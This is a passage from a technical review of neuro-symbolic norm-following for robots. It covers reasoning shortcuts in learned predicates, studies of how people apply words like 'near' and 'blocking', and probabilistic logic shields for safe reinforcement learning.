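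The last row describes what the paper calls disentanglement. If "pedestrian" can depend only on pedestrians and "red light" only on lights, the model can't lump the two together. But disentanglement doesn't make up for missing data. Suppose that in the training images pedestrians appear only at red lights. A detector that never reports a pedestrian then fits every answer, even with fully separate predicates. In a town where people also cross at green lights, the car would hit them, even though the rule hasn't changed. So a reasoning shortcut can also cause a failure when a robot moves to a place with combinations that the old one lacked.

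*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces rsbench, which includes a program, countrss, that counts the ways a network could learn the predicates and still satisfy the rule on the training data. It does this before any training. With complete training data, it finds 6 solutions for a rule that requires three predicates all to be true, one for each way of assigning the three names to the predicates. It finds 24 for a rule about whether an odd number of the three is true, because inverting any two predicates also leaves the answer unchanged. With only one training example, the count for the odd-number rule rises to 192.

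To keep the search manageable, countrss considers only linear maps. For the stop rule, this would leave just the intended solution and the one that swaps pedestrians with red lights. The map that lumps them together isn't linear, so it wouldn't be counted. A count above 1 shows that the rule is ambiguous, but a count of 1 would be weaker evidence that it is safe.

### Right answers from wrong predicates

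The formulas show that shortcuts exist, but training might still tend to avoid them, so Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic methods. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of each answer from the predicate probabilities and the rule. Semantic Loss penalises a network for outputs that break the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) apply a similar penalty using degrees of truth between 0 and 1.

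One task was to add two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with training data that covered every pair of digits. The researchers trained each method repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly. DeepProbLog learned a shortcut in 96.7% of these models, Semantic Loss in 82.9% and LTN in all of them. On the odd-number rule with three predicates, all three methods learned shortcuts every time. When the researchers forced disentanglement, which for digits can be done by processing each one with the same network, the shortcut rate fell to zero on both tasks.

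They then kept the disentanglement and restricted the data to 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, half with only even digits and half with only odd ones. A model can get a sum of 12 by reading 4 and 8 as 5 and 7, and no training pair mixes even and odd digits to expose the error. The F1 scores for the sums were 0.85 for DeepProbLog, 0.99 for Semantic Loss and 0.98 for LTN, but no method scored above 0.003 for the digits themselves.

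The test closest to a real norm used BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard-camera images. The system has to decide which of four actions are safe (moving forward, stopping, turning left, turning right), using traffic rules with 21 predicates such as "red light", "obstacle" and "road clear". Trained on the actions alone, DeepProbLog scored 0.71 for the actions and 0.39 for the predicates. For some actions, it predicted the same combination of predicates whatever the true combination was.

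Shortcuts explain only part of the low predicate score. When the researchers trained the detector directly on predicate labels, it reached only 0.60, partly because some labels for left turns were poor. The difference of 0.21 is a better estimate of the harm from training on actions alone. The detector trained on labels was worse at choosing actions, with a score of 0.65, so an engineer who selected a system by its action score would have picked the one with the worse predicates.

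### After the rule changes

BDD-OIA has no images for a changed rule, so Bortolotti and colleagues built SDD-OIA, a counterpart made of computer-generated traffic scenes. They trained each system under ordinary traffic rules and then tested it under the rules for ambulances, which may cross red lights in an emergency. For comparison, they included an ordinary network that maps images directly to actions and one that starts from the features of CLIP, a pretrained image model.

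| System | Actions, original rules | Predicates | Actions, emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Network with CLIP features | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

All figures are F1 scores averaged over ten runs. The ordinary network did best under the original rules and worst under the new ones, which is consistent with the argument for explicit rules. Both neuro-symbolic systems kept more of their performance, even with poor predicates. But the network with CLIP features did best after the change, although it has no explicit rules to replace.

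That last result is hard to interpret. A network that cannot receive the new rule could score 0.81 only if the old and new rules agree on many of the test scenes, or if some answers that are wrong under the old rule happen to be right under the new one. The predicate scores for the two networks are also less reliable, because the researchers had to extract predicates from the networks' internal features after training, using a method that can add noise. The researchers also didn't test DeepProbLog with well-labelled predicates under the emergency rules, so it isn't clear how much of its 0.18 loss comes from shortcuts and how much from ordinary errors of perception.

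Still, this is one of the few experiments that compare explicit rules with end-to-end learning after a change of rule. The explicit rule had an advantage over an ordinary network but not over a network with good pretrained features.

### Labels, extra objectives and extra rules

In the experiment with even and odd digits, Marconato and colleagues tried three additions to training, separately and together. The first was labels for some predicates. The second was a reconstruction loss, which requires a second network to redraw the image from the predicates and some variables for handwriting style. This is difficult if two different digits receive the same value. The third was an entropy term, which rewards the detector for using all digit values about equally often. The table gives the F1 scores for the digits.

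| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| entropy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| some labels | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| entropy and some labels | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
| all three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

Reconstruction alone did not help. Based on the counting formula, the likely reason is that reconstruction rules out solutions that merge two values, but the shortcuts here can exchange values without merging any. In the driving example, reconstruction would also leave the solution that swaps pedestrians with red lights, under which the ambulance would stop for red lights and drive at pedestrians.

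Adding a few labels alone did not help DeepProbLog or LTN, but adding them with the entropy term was very effective. Semantic Loss stayed below 0.5 even with all three remedies. The researchers think this is because it predicts the answer with a separate neural layer, which gives the predicates more freedom. So a remedy that works for one method may not work for another.

Labels were more dependable on the driving images. They raised DeepProbLog's predicate score from 0.39 to 0.60, while its action score fell from 0.71 to 0.68. The entropy term alone raised the predicate score to 0.48 and left the action score about the same.

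Training on several rules at once gave the best result without any labels. The researchers showed the network three pairs of digits and asked for the sum, the product, or both. With the sum alone, all three methods had a digit score of 0. With the product alone, scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.78. With both, every method reached at least 0.98.

Marconato and colleagues prove that training on several rules leaves only the solutions that fit all of them, which explains this improvement. Many pairs of numbers add up to 6 and several multiply to 8, but only 2 and 4 do both. Swapping 2 and 4 would still fit both rules, unless another training pair contains one of them with a different digit.

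### Making the ambiguity visible

If neither labels nor further rules are available, it may still help to know which predicates are doubtful, but an ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor does not indicate this. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) reports tests in which DeepProbLog learned to add digits from a restricted set of pairs. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was only 0.02 for the sums but 0.69 for the digits, so checking the sums alone would not have revealed the problem.

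The BEARS method trains several detectors one after another. Each has to get the answers right, and gets an extra reward when its predicate probabilities differ from the average of the earlier detectors. BEARS then averages their predictions. One detector might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", while another labels both "pedestrian". For either object, their average gives each of the two predicates a probability of 0.5, but it stays confident about green lights, on which the detectors agree. Any such average still fits the training answers, so BEARS can add uncertainty about the predicates without necessarily making the answers worse.

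On the digits, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error from 0.69 to 0.37, and from 0.87 to 0.38 for pairs that weren't in training. On BDD-OIA, the error for all predicates together fell from 0.84 to 0.58, while an ordinary ensemble, whose members don't receive this extra reward, reached only 0.79. The improvement was larger within groups of predicates. For example, the error fell from 0.75 to 0.14 for those that determine whether to go forward or stop. BEARS takes longer to train, since the experiments used 5 to 10 detectors instead of one.

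An error of 0.58 is still large, and awareness does not resolve the ambiguity. An ambulance that stops whenever "pedestrian" has a probability of at least 0.5 would stop for the pedestrians in the example above, but it would also stop at every red light, which the emergency rule was meant to avoid. Tests of shields show more generally how well a robot can act on uncertain predicates.

BEARS is more useful for deciding what to label. An experiment with coloured shapes began with labels for ten red squares, followed by requests for labels on the objects whose predicates were most uncertain. Predicate accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests when BEARS estimated the uncertainty, but levelled off at about 75% with DeepProbLog's own estimates, no better than when objects were chosen at random.

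### Symmetries in the rules

Two papers from 2026 study the problem by analyzing the rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats shortcuts as symmetries, which are ways of rearranging the predicates' meanings that leave every constraint satisfied. Suppose a network has four outputs, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only constraints are that the first and last add up to 3 and the middle two add up to 3. Eight assignments of the four digits satisfy these constraints, but only one is intended.

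An engineer might check for shortcuts by swapping two meanings at a time. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this check is necessary for a unique solution when each output has its own meaning, but show that it isn't sufficient. If three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the previous one (with 0 following 2), swapping any two meanings breaks a constraint, but shifting all three by one place satisfies every constraint.

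Deciding whether a set of constraints has only the intended solution is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, a logic solver found a shortcut in about half a second or less on eight tasks from rsbench. For BDD-OIA, it reached its limit of 10,000 alternative solutions. But Takemura and colleagues used only a handful of artificial examples for that task, so the full training set may allow far fewer.

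They also tested a repair that finds a shortcut, fixes the meaning of one output the shortcut gets wrong, and repeats. BDD-OIA needed 21 fixes. The network has 21 outputs and the procedure never needs to fix the same one twice, so the repair amounted to specifying the meaning of every predicate. On SDD-OIA, which also has 21 outputs, the procedure failed to finish within 100 rounds. Fixing all 21 outputs should have left only the intended solution, so the failure probably has more to do with how they implemented or set up the test than with weak constraints, which they blame.

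Smaller problems need less help. In the example with four outputs, asking what the first one means leaves two of the eight solutions, and then asking about the second leaves one. For a real detector, an engineer could answer such questions by looking at a few images for each output.

### Satisfying a conditional by never triggering it

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, test a different way of connecting the network to the rules. They write the rules as a matrix in which each network output corresponds to one logical statement, so when a rule is broken, the correction goes to the outputs responsible.

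Their first experiment concerns conditional rules, which are common among norms. The network gets labelled images of every digit except 6. For 6, it gets only unlabelled images and the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the original is a 6". The network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about 6 by never reporting a 9 for a turned image. With Semantic Loss, the network did exactly this and recognised none of the sixes. DeepProbLog also recognised none. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and DeepStochLog, an older method based on grammars, recognised 97.7%. On USPS, a second set of digit images, these last two methods recognised only 42.4% and 56.6%, respectively.

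The corridor robot's speed rule has this form. If engineers rewarded the "near" detector whenever "if near, then slow" came out true, the detector could earn the full reward by never reporting that anyone is near. Training it to predict a supervisor's verdict on each step avoids this particular problem, because a detector that never reports "near" cannot predict any violations.

Takemura and Inoue's second experiment uses the sums 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. Two wrong ways of labeling the digit images fit these sums as well as the correct one. One labels 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, and the other labels them as 4, 1 and 2. Both get only 0 and 1 right, which make up about two fifths of the test images, and the matrix method scored 41.1%. Its accuracy rose to 99.5% as the researchers added sums of 0 with 2, 3 and 4.

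In principle, adding 0+2 alone removes the ambiguity, because it fixes 2, which fixes 3 and 4. With that one addition, NeurASP, an earlier system, reached 97.4%, while the matrix method reached 68.3%. The improvement therefore comes at least as much from the extra rules as from the matrix. The comparison also calls for caution because the example rules printed in the paper require the particular digits 2 and 3 for a sum of 5, which comes close to labelling them. In addition, DeepProbLog scores 0.2% here, against about 43% on the same task in the BEARS experiments. A model that had learned the sums would at least recognise 0, so this baseline probably failed to train properly.

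Marconato and colleagues argue in their introduction that designing a different neuro-symbolic architecture isn't enough to prevent shortcuts, while Takemura and Inoue credit their architecture with reducing them. These claims are compatible. If several solutions fit the data equally well, the training answers give no reason to prefer the intended one, but the architecture affects which solutions a network can represent and which it is likely to reach.

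### When training on several rules is enough

Pannacci and colleagues' agent learned correct labels from rewards alone, and the digit models learned correct digits from sums and products. These successes are consistent with the theory, and the counting formula shows when to expect them. When the training data cover every situation, all solutions that fit the training rules will also obey a new rule if, for each pair of situations the new rule treats differently, at least one training rule also treats them differently.

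The stop rule fails this test for the emergency rule, because it requires the same action for a pedestrian at a green light as for a red light with no pedestrian. Training on both rules makes the car reliable under either. But the car could still fail under a third rule, "switch on the siren at every red light", because neither of the first two rules distinguishes a pedestrian at a red light from a pedestrian at a green one.

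Pannacci and colleagues' 10,000 formulas were almost ideal in this respect. The test formulas required no distinctions that training hadn't already required, and two propositions could not hold at once, as they do when a pedestrian is at a red light.

A hospital has far fewer rules, and it writes them to prevent accidents. Suppose the corridor robot learns "near" only from a supervisor's verdicts on the speed rule. When the robot is already slow, the verdict is "no violation" whether or not somebody is near, so training never tests the detector at low speed. If the images reveal the robot's speed, for instance through motion blur, the detector could learn to report "near" only when they are blurred. Then the second hospital adds a rule that the robot must chime whenever it is near a person. The robot rolls up slowly behind a walking patient, and because its images are sharp, the detector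 doesn't report "near" and the robot doesn't chime. The engineers could prevent this by having the supervisor judge the chime rule during training too. They could also label a few hundred images taken at low speed by whether anybody was within 1.5 metres.

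## Studies of how people apply the words in a norm

Even with a sensor that finds every person and measures every distance to the centimetre, the corridor robot can't work out from these measurements alone whether it is near somebody, because the first hospital chose the threshold of 1.5 metres. "Blocking" has no numerical threshold at all. A detector is accurate only relative to how some group of people uses a word, and that use can differ between countries and rooms, and even between two ways of asking the same question.

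### Clear cases and borderline cases

In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. In the penumbra, whoever applies the rule has to decide the answer rather than deduce it. Learning the exact weight and top speed of a pair of roller skates would not tell a park keeper whether they are a vehicle.

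Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected in the same year that even the clear cases depend on what the rule is for. He imagined townspeople who want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule forbids it.

If Hart is right, the hospital can train a "blocking" detector on clear cases and have the staff settle the rest. Fuller's view implies that such a detector can also go wrong on clear cases. For example, a robot parked across the door of a disused storeroom physically blocks it, but the staff may not think it has broken any rule.

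### Preferred distances in 42 countries

"Near" looks easier, since it depends mostly on distance. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) measured how much the comfortable distance varies among 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. Each participant saw a scale from 0 to 220 cm with a human figure at either end. They imagined being one of the figures and marked how close the other could come during a conversation before it became uncomfortable, answering separately for a stranger, an acquaintance and a close person.

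*You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* (Jarrett, 2017) gives approximate averages for some of the countries. For strangers, they range from 80 cm in Argentina to 140 cm in Romania, with England near the middle at 1 metre. The original paper also states overall averages of 135.1 cm for strangers, 91.7 cm for acquaintances and 31.9 cm for close persons. These are unsuitable as engineering thresholds because they match the intercepts of the paper's statistical models, which are the distances the models predict when age, temperature and all other predictors are zero. The 31.9 cm figure also can't be an overall average, because Norway, the country with the smallest average distance for close persons, is at about 40 cm.

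The ranking of countries by preferred distance depends on the relationship. Romanians keep strangers farthest away, but they let a close person come to about 50 cm, one of the shortest distances in the study. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* reports that people in Saudi Arabia keep close persons farther away than Argentinians keep strangers. An engineer therefore can't convert one country's thresholds into another's by scaling them all by the same factor. For each additional degree of average temperature, people preferred strangers to be 0.8 cm closer but close persons to be 1.3 cm farther away. Women preferred about 4 cm more distance from strangers than men did, a small difference compared with the 60 cm between Argentina and Romania.

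Romania's first place is uncertain, because only 56 people took part there and 48 of them were women. Sorokowska and colleagues measured preferences on paper, and they caution that people may behave differently. The results are good evidence that the comfortable distance varies between places, but the study didn't involve robots, so it doesn't give the right distance for one.

### The robot's threshold in three countries

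To see how much such differences could matter, assume that people treat a passing robot like a stranger who has come to talk, and call it "near" when it is closer than their preferred distance. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* reports the spread of preferences within one country. Its 614 Croatian participants preferred to stay an average of 109 cm from strangers, with a standard deviation of 29 cm. If preferences are normally distributed with this standard deviation in every country, the share of people who would call the robot near is as follows.

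| Distance of the robot | Argentina | England | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 1.0 m | 24% | 50% | 92% |
| 1.2 m | 8% | 24% | 76% |
| 1.5 m | 1% | 4% | 36% |
| 2.0 m | under 1% | under 1% | 2% |

Suppose engineers in Argentina set the threshold at 1.2 metres, so the robot passes people at full speed at just over that distance. About 8 in 100 people there would say it broke the speed rule. In Romania 76 in 100 would, so moving the robot there would flip at least 68 of every 100 judgements, even though its distance sensor is exact in both countries. Moving it to England instead would flip only about 16. Both moves are examples of meaning shift.

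The meaning can also change over time in the same place. Welsch, Wessels and colleagues (2021), in *Physical distancing and the perception of interpersonal distance in the COVID-19 crisis*, interviewed 136 people in Germany during the first wave of infections in 2020. Participants preferred larger distances than before the pandemic, so a threshold measured in 2019 would have been out of date within months. They expected part of the change to last, and in follow-up interviews that August and October, their preferred distance varied with the number of infections.

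People's estimates of distance can change as well. Givon-Benjio, Sokolover and colleagues (2024) found in *Perception of interpersonal distance and social distancing before and during COVID-19 pandemic* that after the outbreak people perceived others as farther away than they really were. Engineers who ask staff to judge by eye whether somebody was within 1.5 metres may therefore get biased labels, even though the definition is exact.

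### Judging a fact and judging a violation

The labels that local staff give depend on the question they are asked. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) wrote four fictional codes for *Judging facts, judging norms*: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code listed three features, and an item violated the code if it had at least one of them. For example, a dog violated the pet code if it was large, was poorly groomed or looked aggressive.

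In the descriptive condition, participants who did not know the rule looked at a picture of a dog and said whether it had each feature. The researchers then applied the rule, counting any "yes" as a violation. In the normative condition, other participants read the rule, judged whether the dog violated it, and then marked the features that justified their judgement. Each code had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 people in each condition labelled each one.

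The descriptive condition produced more violations than the other condition under all four codes, which suggests that a verdict is not simply the rule applied to the facts. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The share of items on which the two groups differed significantly ranged from 3.5% for comments to 37.8% for meals. Among the more contentious meals, where at least 20% of the descriptive labels disagreed, that share was 63%.

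Ordinary disagreement about words like "large" can't explain this, because it would affect both groups equally. To test other explanations, Balagopalan and colleagues told the descriptive group what the labels were about, such as whether a dog would suit small indoor spaces, but the difference remained. Asking about the facts before the violation, or about compliance instead of violation, did not significantly change the verdicts. The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge a violation because a wrong accusation, unlike a wrong description, can harm somebody.

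The difference already appears in the individual predicates. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer people said the feature was present when judging a violation. Combining predicates can enlarge a small difference. If 10% of people report each of three features, and their answers are independent, 27% report at least one. If 15% report each feature, 39% report at least one.

The researchers trained image and text classifiers on either descriptive or normative labels and tested them against people's verdicts about violations. The classifiers trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and reported more violations where people saw none. The loss of accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. On comments, switching the smaller language model from descriptive to normative labels raised accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1%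 from using a larger model with descriptive labels.

The bound on wrong verdicts for the corridor robot relied on the assumption that correct labels always give the correct verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues' results undermine this assumption. If engineers train the "blocking" detector on staff's answers to "is the robot blocking the doorway?" for a set of photographs, it could reproduce every answer and still report violations where the same staff would see none. Under the norm cost, these are false alarms, and better perception would not remove them.

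Engineers could instead ask the staff whether the robot broke the rule, but those labels might suit only that rule. Suppose the hospital later adds the rule "if a linen cart is blocking a doorway, call a porter". Staff may be quicker to say that a cart is "blocking" a doorway, because nobody gets the blame. With a detector trained on verdicts about the robot, porters would then be called too rarely. Asking about violations could therefore correct the wrong verdicts but reduce the transfer across rules that makes explicit norms attractive. By how much is unknown, because the experiment didn't include two rules that share a feature.

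The size of the effect in a hospital is also hard to predict. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so a random sample would probably contain fewer contested cases. All participants worked on one online platform and lived in the United States or Canada. If people give the benefit of the doubt to avoid harming someone, they may give less of it to a robot.

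### Norms that change at the door

What people accept changes from room to room, even within one building. In *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts* (2017), Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle showed participants pictures of everyday scenes and asked whether particular actions were permitted. All participants said that talking was permitted in a boardroom, but 42% said so for a library. For walking, the figures were 32% in the boardroom and 91% in the library.

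The researchers attach a context and an interval [α, β] to every norm. The lower limit α is the total support for the statement that the norm holds in that context. The upper limit β is 1 minus the total support for the statement that it does not hold. An agent with no evidence starts at [0, 1], and the interval narrows as evidence comes in. The centre of the interval indicates how much people endorse the norm, and a wider interval means the agent has less evidence.

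Two simulated agents then learned from the participants' answers while moving from the library into the boardroom. The first agent's room was always known, but the second's was uncertain near the door, so the second agent counted the answers it received there towards both rooms.

| Action and room | People who permit it | Agent sure of the room | Agent unsure at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, library | 42% | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.57 to 0.78 |
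| Talking, boardroom | 100% | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.69 to 0.91 |
| Walking, library | 91% | 0.57 to 0.94 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Walking, boardroom | 32% | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.33 to 0.55 |

The experiment covered ten combinations of action and room for which human data existed. The first agent's intervals contained the human figure in all ten, while the second agent's missed it in six, sometimes by a tiny amount. The second agent's intervals for talking and walking were also narrower than the first's, because it had counted more answers for each room. An engineer who took a narrow interval as a sign of reliability would have trusted the wrong agent. These results come from single runs, but the cause is general. The interval measures how much evidence the agent has collected, so it can't show when some of that evidence belongs to another room.

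The corridor robot would often be in the second agent's position, since it has to judge "blocking" at doorways. Recognising the context may require more than locating the robot on a map. Malle and colleagues say a context includes the time of day, the kind of event, who is present and in what role, and the agent's own role, each of which is another predicate that needs a detector.

Prohibitions seem to depend on context less than prescriptions do. In Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, 80 participants typed what one is supposed to do, or not allowed to do, in pictured scenes. Of the ten most common prescriptions for each of eight scenes, 87.5% appeared for only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. This is mildly encouraging for a prohibition such as the doorway rule. But the participants only listed rules, and staff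 on two wards can share the rule "do not block the doorway" while disagreeing about what blocks it.

### Predicates that no image shows

Rules such as "do not throw away other people's things" depend on ownership, which has no reliable visible sign. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that estimates the probability that each object belongs to each known person. It bases these estimates on what people claim, the object's location and colour, and when each person last handled it.

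The robot also learns from reprimands, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) · P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot assigns a 30% probability to a mug having an owner, and its only rule against throwing things away concerns owned objects. If somebody forbids it to throw the mug away, that probability rises to 0.3/0.3 = 1. If the robot also had a rule against throwing away red objects, and was 50% sure that the mug was red, the probability that throwing it away was forbidden would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 before the reprimand. The reprimand would then raise the probability of ownership only to 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46. What the robot learns about ownership from a reprimand therefore depends on its other rules.

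In simulations with 20 blocks and three people, the system learned who owned half of the blocks and predicted the owners of the rest with an accuracy of 90% and an F1 score of 0.76. But the cues to ownership were unusually good. Each person's blocks lay close together, and their owner handled them about once every ten seconds, while anyone else did so about once every 1,000 seconds. In a hospital, a wheelchair may stand by one patient's bed and carry only her all week, yet belong to the ward. Even with a good camera, a robot trained in a hospital where patients bring their own wheelchairs would wrongly conclude that it was hers.

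Uncertain ownership also made the rules harder to learn. When the robot had information for every object about which actions were allowed, the rules it learned were 99.5% accurate with certain ownership and 88.9% accurate when its confidence in each owner was only 40% to 80%. With this information for only a quarter of the objects, accuracy fell to 78.7% and 76.1%, so the shortage of examples mattered much more than the uncertainty. Assuming that every action was allowed would have been 58.3% accurate.

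In a further test, the robot had to collect every object it was allowed to. It learned the rules with 97.5% accuracy, but its accuracy on ownership was only 34.4%. Only one person's belongings mattered for this task, so the robot was never told who owned the other objects. As with reasoning shortcuts, accurate judgments under the current rules did not show that the ownership predicate would work in a new rule.

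What people say can also change a robot's judgment of who owns an object. In a demonstration with a real robot, a second user ordered it to throw away an object that it believed belonged to the first user, and the robot refused. When the second user then claimed the object as his alone, the robot threw it away. A hospital robot that used this ownership predicate would have to judge whom to believe.

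### Setting the threshold locally

An advocate of explicit rules can answer much of this by making the threshold an argument of the predicate. The speed rule then becomes

G ( near(robot, person, d) → slow(robot) )

where near(robot, person, d) means "within distance d", and each hospital chooses its own d. The formula and the distance sensor move unchanged, and the engineers replace one number instead of retraining a penalty network. Malle, Rosen and colleagues apply the same idea to whole norms by making the community and the context explicit parts of each one. Their procedure begins with finding out the norms of the community where the robot will work. For a nursing robot, they would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people concerned. Users then comment on the actions the system proposes, and it corrects its norms before a physical robot goes into service.

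The reply is convincing for "near", but somebody has to measure d. With the Croatian spread of 29 cm, a survey needs about 32 people to estimate a local average to within 10 cm at 95% confidence, and about 127 to estimate it to within 5 cm. If patients, visitors and staff need separate thresholds in both corridors and waiting rooms, the survey has to estimate six averages, which takes about 192 answers even to within 10 cm. The robot must then also distinguish visitors from staff, which adds a detector that can fail in the new building.

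A cautious threshold of 2 metres would work in all three countries without a survey, because in the calculation above hardly anyone in any of them would call a robot near at that distance. But in a corridor 2 metres wide, the robot would have to slow down for everyone it met, including the many people who wouldn't have minded, so the hospital's deliveries would be slower.

For "blocking", a suitable argument might be the width of the gap the robot leaves. The rehabilitation ward could then require enough room for a wheelchair, which would deal with the two hospitals' different uses of the word. But staff may also care how long the robot stands there, whether anyone is waiting, and whether the door leads to a ward or a disused storeroom. Each of these needs another argument, a local value and usually a detector, and Hart's borderline cases suggest that no list will be complete. The shared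 rule also specifies less with every condition that engineers move into the local settings. In the extreme case, the rule "never do what the staff here call blocking" fits every hospital unchanged, but the robot has to learn everything it means from local labels.

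## Tests of shields and calibration methods for uncertain predicates

Until the engineers collect local labels, the corridor robot has to work in the second hospital with detectors that nobody has checked there. If the "near" detector gives a probability of 0.4 that somebody is near, slowing down may still be wise, even though it is more likely that nobody is. A shield can make that decision. It sits between the policy and the motors and uses the rule to block actions or make them less likely.

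### From predicate probabilities to actions

Many shields need a definite yes or no for every predicate. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, designed one that works with probabilities. At every step:

1. The policy gives each action a probability.
2. A neural network looks at the image and gives each predicate a probability.
3. A program written in ProbLog, a logic language whose facts carry probabilities, contains the rule. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of all combinations of facts under which the action is safe.
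4. The shield multiplies each action's probability by its probability of being safe, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

As a formula:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

Here π is the original policy, π⁺ is the shielded policy, and P_π(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) over the actions π might take.

In an invented example of the speed rule, the robot sees two blurred shapes, and the detector gives each a 0.4 probability of being a person within 1.5 metres. If the two are independent, the chance that nobody is near is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Full speed therefore has a 0.36 chance of obeying the rule, while going slowly always obeys it.

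| Action | Policy | Chance of obeying the rule | Product | After the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.288 | 0.59 |
| Slow | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.41 |

The shield raises the robot's chance of obeying the rule from 49% to 62%. A shield that first rounded each probability to yes or no would treat the corridor as empty and leave that chance at 49%.

But 59% is still a high probability of speeding past someone who is probably there. If the unshielded policy chose full speed 99% of the time, the shielded policy would still choose it 97% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also train the policy through the shield, with a penalty of −log P_π⁺(safe | s) times an adjustable weight. The penalty is zero only when every action the shielded policy might take is certain to be safe.

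### Three games with nearly perfect sensors

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three games. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15 by 15 grid without stepping into a fire. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, a car must stay off the grass. Each game had two versions, and every agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The noisy sensors were neural networks with accuracy above 99%.

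One comparison agent had no shield. Another, VSRL, used a shield that rounds the sensor outputs and rejects any action it classifies as unsafe. A third used the same shield but with a small probability of accepting any action. The table averages the results over the six versions. Violations are cumulative from the start of training, and both measures are scaled so that 1 is the top of the range for each version.

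| Agent | Return, exact sensors | Violations, exact sensors | Return, noisy sensors | Violations, noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSRL | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| VSRL with random acceptance | – | – | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Probabilistic logic shield | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

The agent without a shield had a return of 0.64 and violations of 0.78. The probabilistic shield was clearly the safest and did not reduce return. Its lead over VSRL was as large with exact sensors as with noisy ones, so the lead can't come mainly from better handling of uncertainty. VSRL had slightly fewer violations with noisy sensors than with exact ones, which doesn't support Yang and colleagues' argument that rounding the sensor outputs harms safety.

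The training penalty explains more of the probabilistic shield's lead over VSRL. Without the penalty, the shield's violations with noisy sensors averaged 0.49, fairly close to VSRL's 0.55. The researchers also chose the penalty weight separately for each version, taking the value with the fewest violations, which makes the result look slightly better than it should.

In Car Racing, VSRL went onto the grass more often than the agent with no shield, even with exact sensors. Accurate detection couldn't prevent this because the predicates recorded where the grass was but not the car's momentum, so the car could already be sliding by the time the shield rejected an action.

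In Pacman, looking three steps ahead instead of one reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased the number of sensors from 4 to 24. Evaluating the program with four steps of look-ahead took 27 seconds. When a robot moves to a new building, each extra sensor is another detector that can fail there.

### Longer plans and several agents

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, get a longer view without the extra sensors. They apply the shield to options, which are behaviours that last for many steps, such as "drive to the next intersection". The safety of option o in state s is

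P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s₀, a₀) × P(safe | s₁, a₁) × … ]

The product runs over the steps of the option, and E is the average over the ways the option might unfold. A second network, the critic, learns this average from experience, and the shield then reweights options the same way it reweights single actions.

They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town in which pedestrians occupy the shortest route during school hours. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move regardless of the action it chose. There the method had 98% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic was trained alongside the policy. On a larger map, the one-step shield also had few violations, but its agent never learned to reach the goal.

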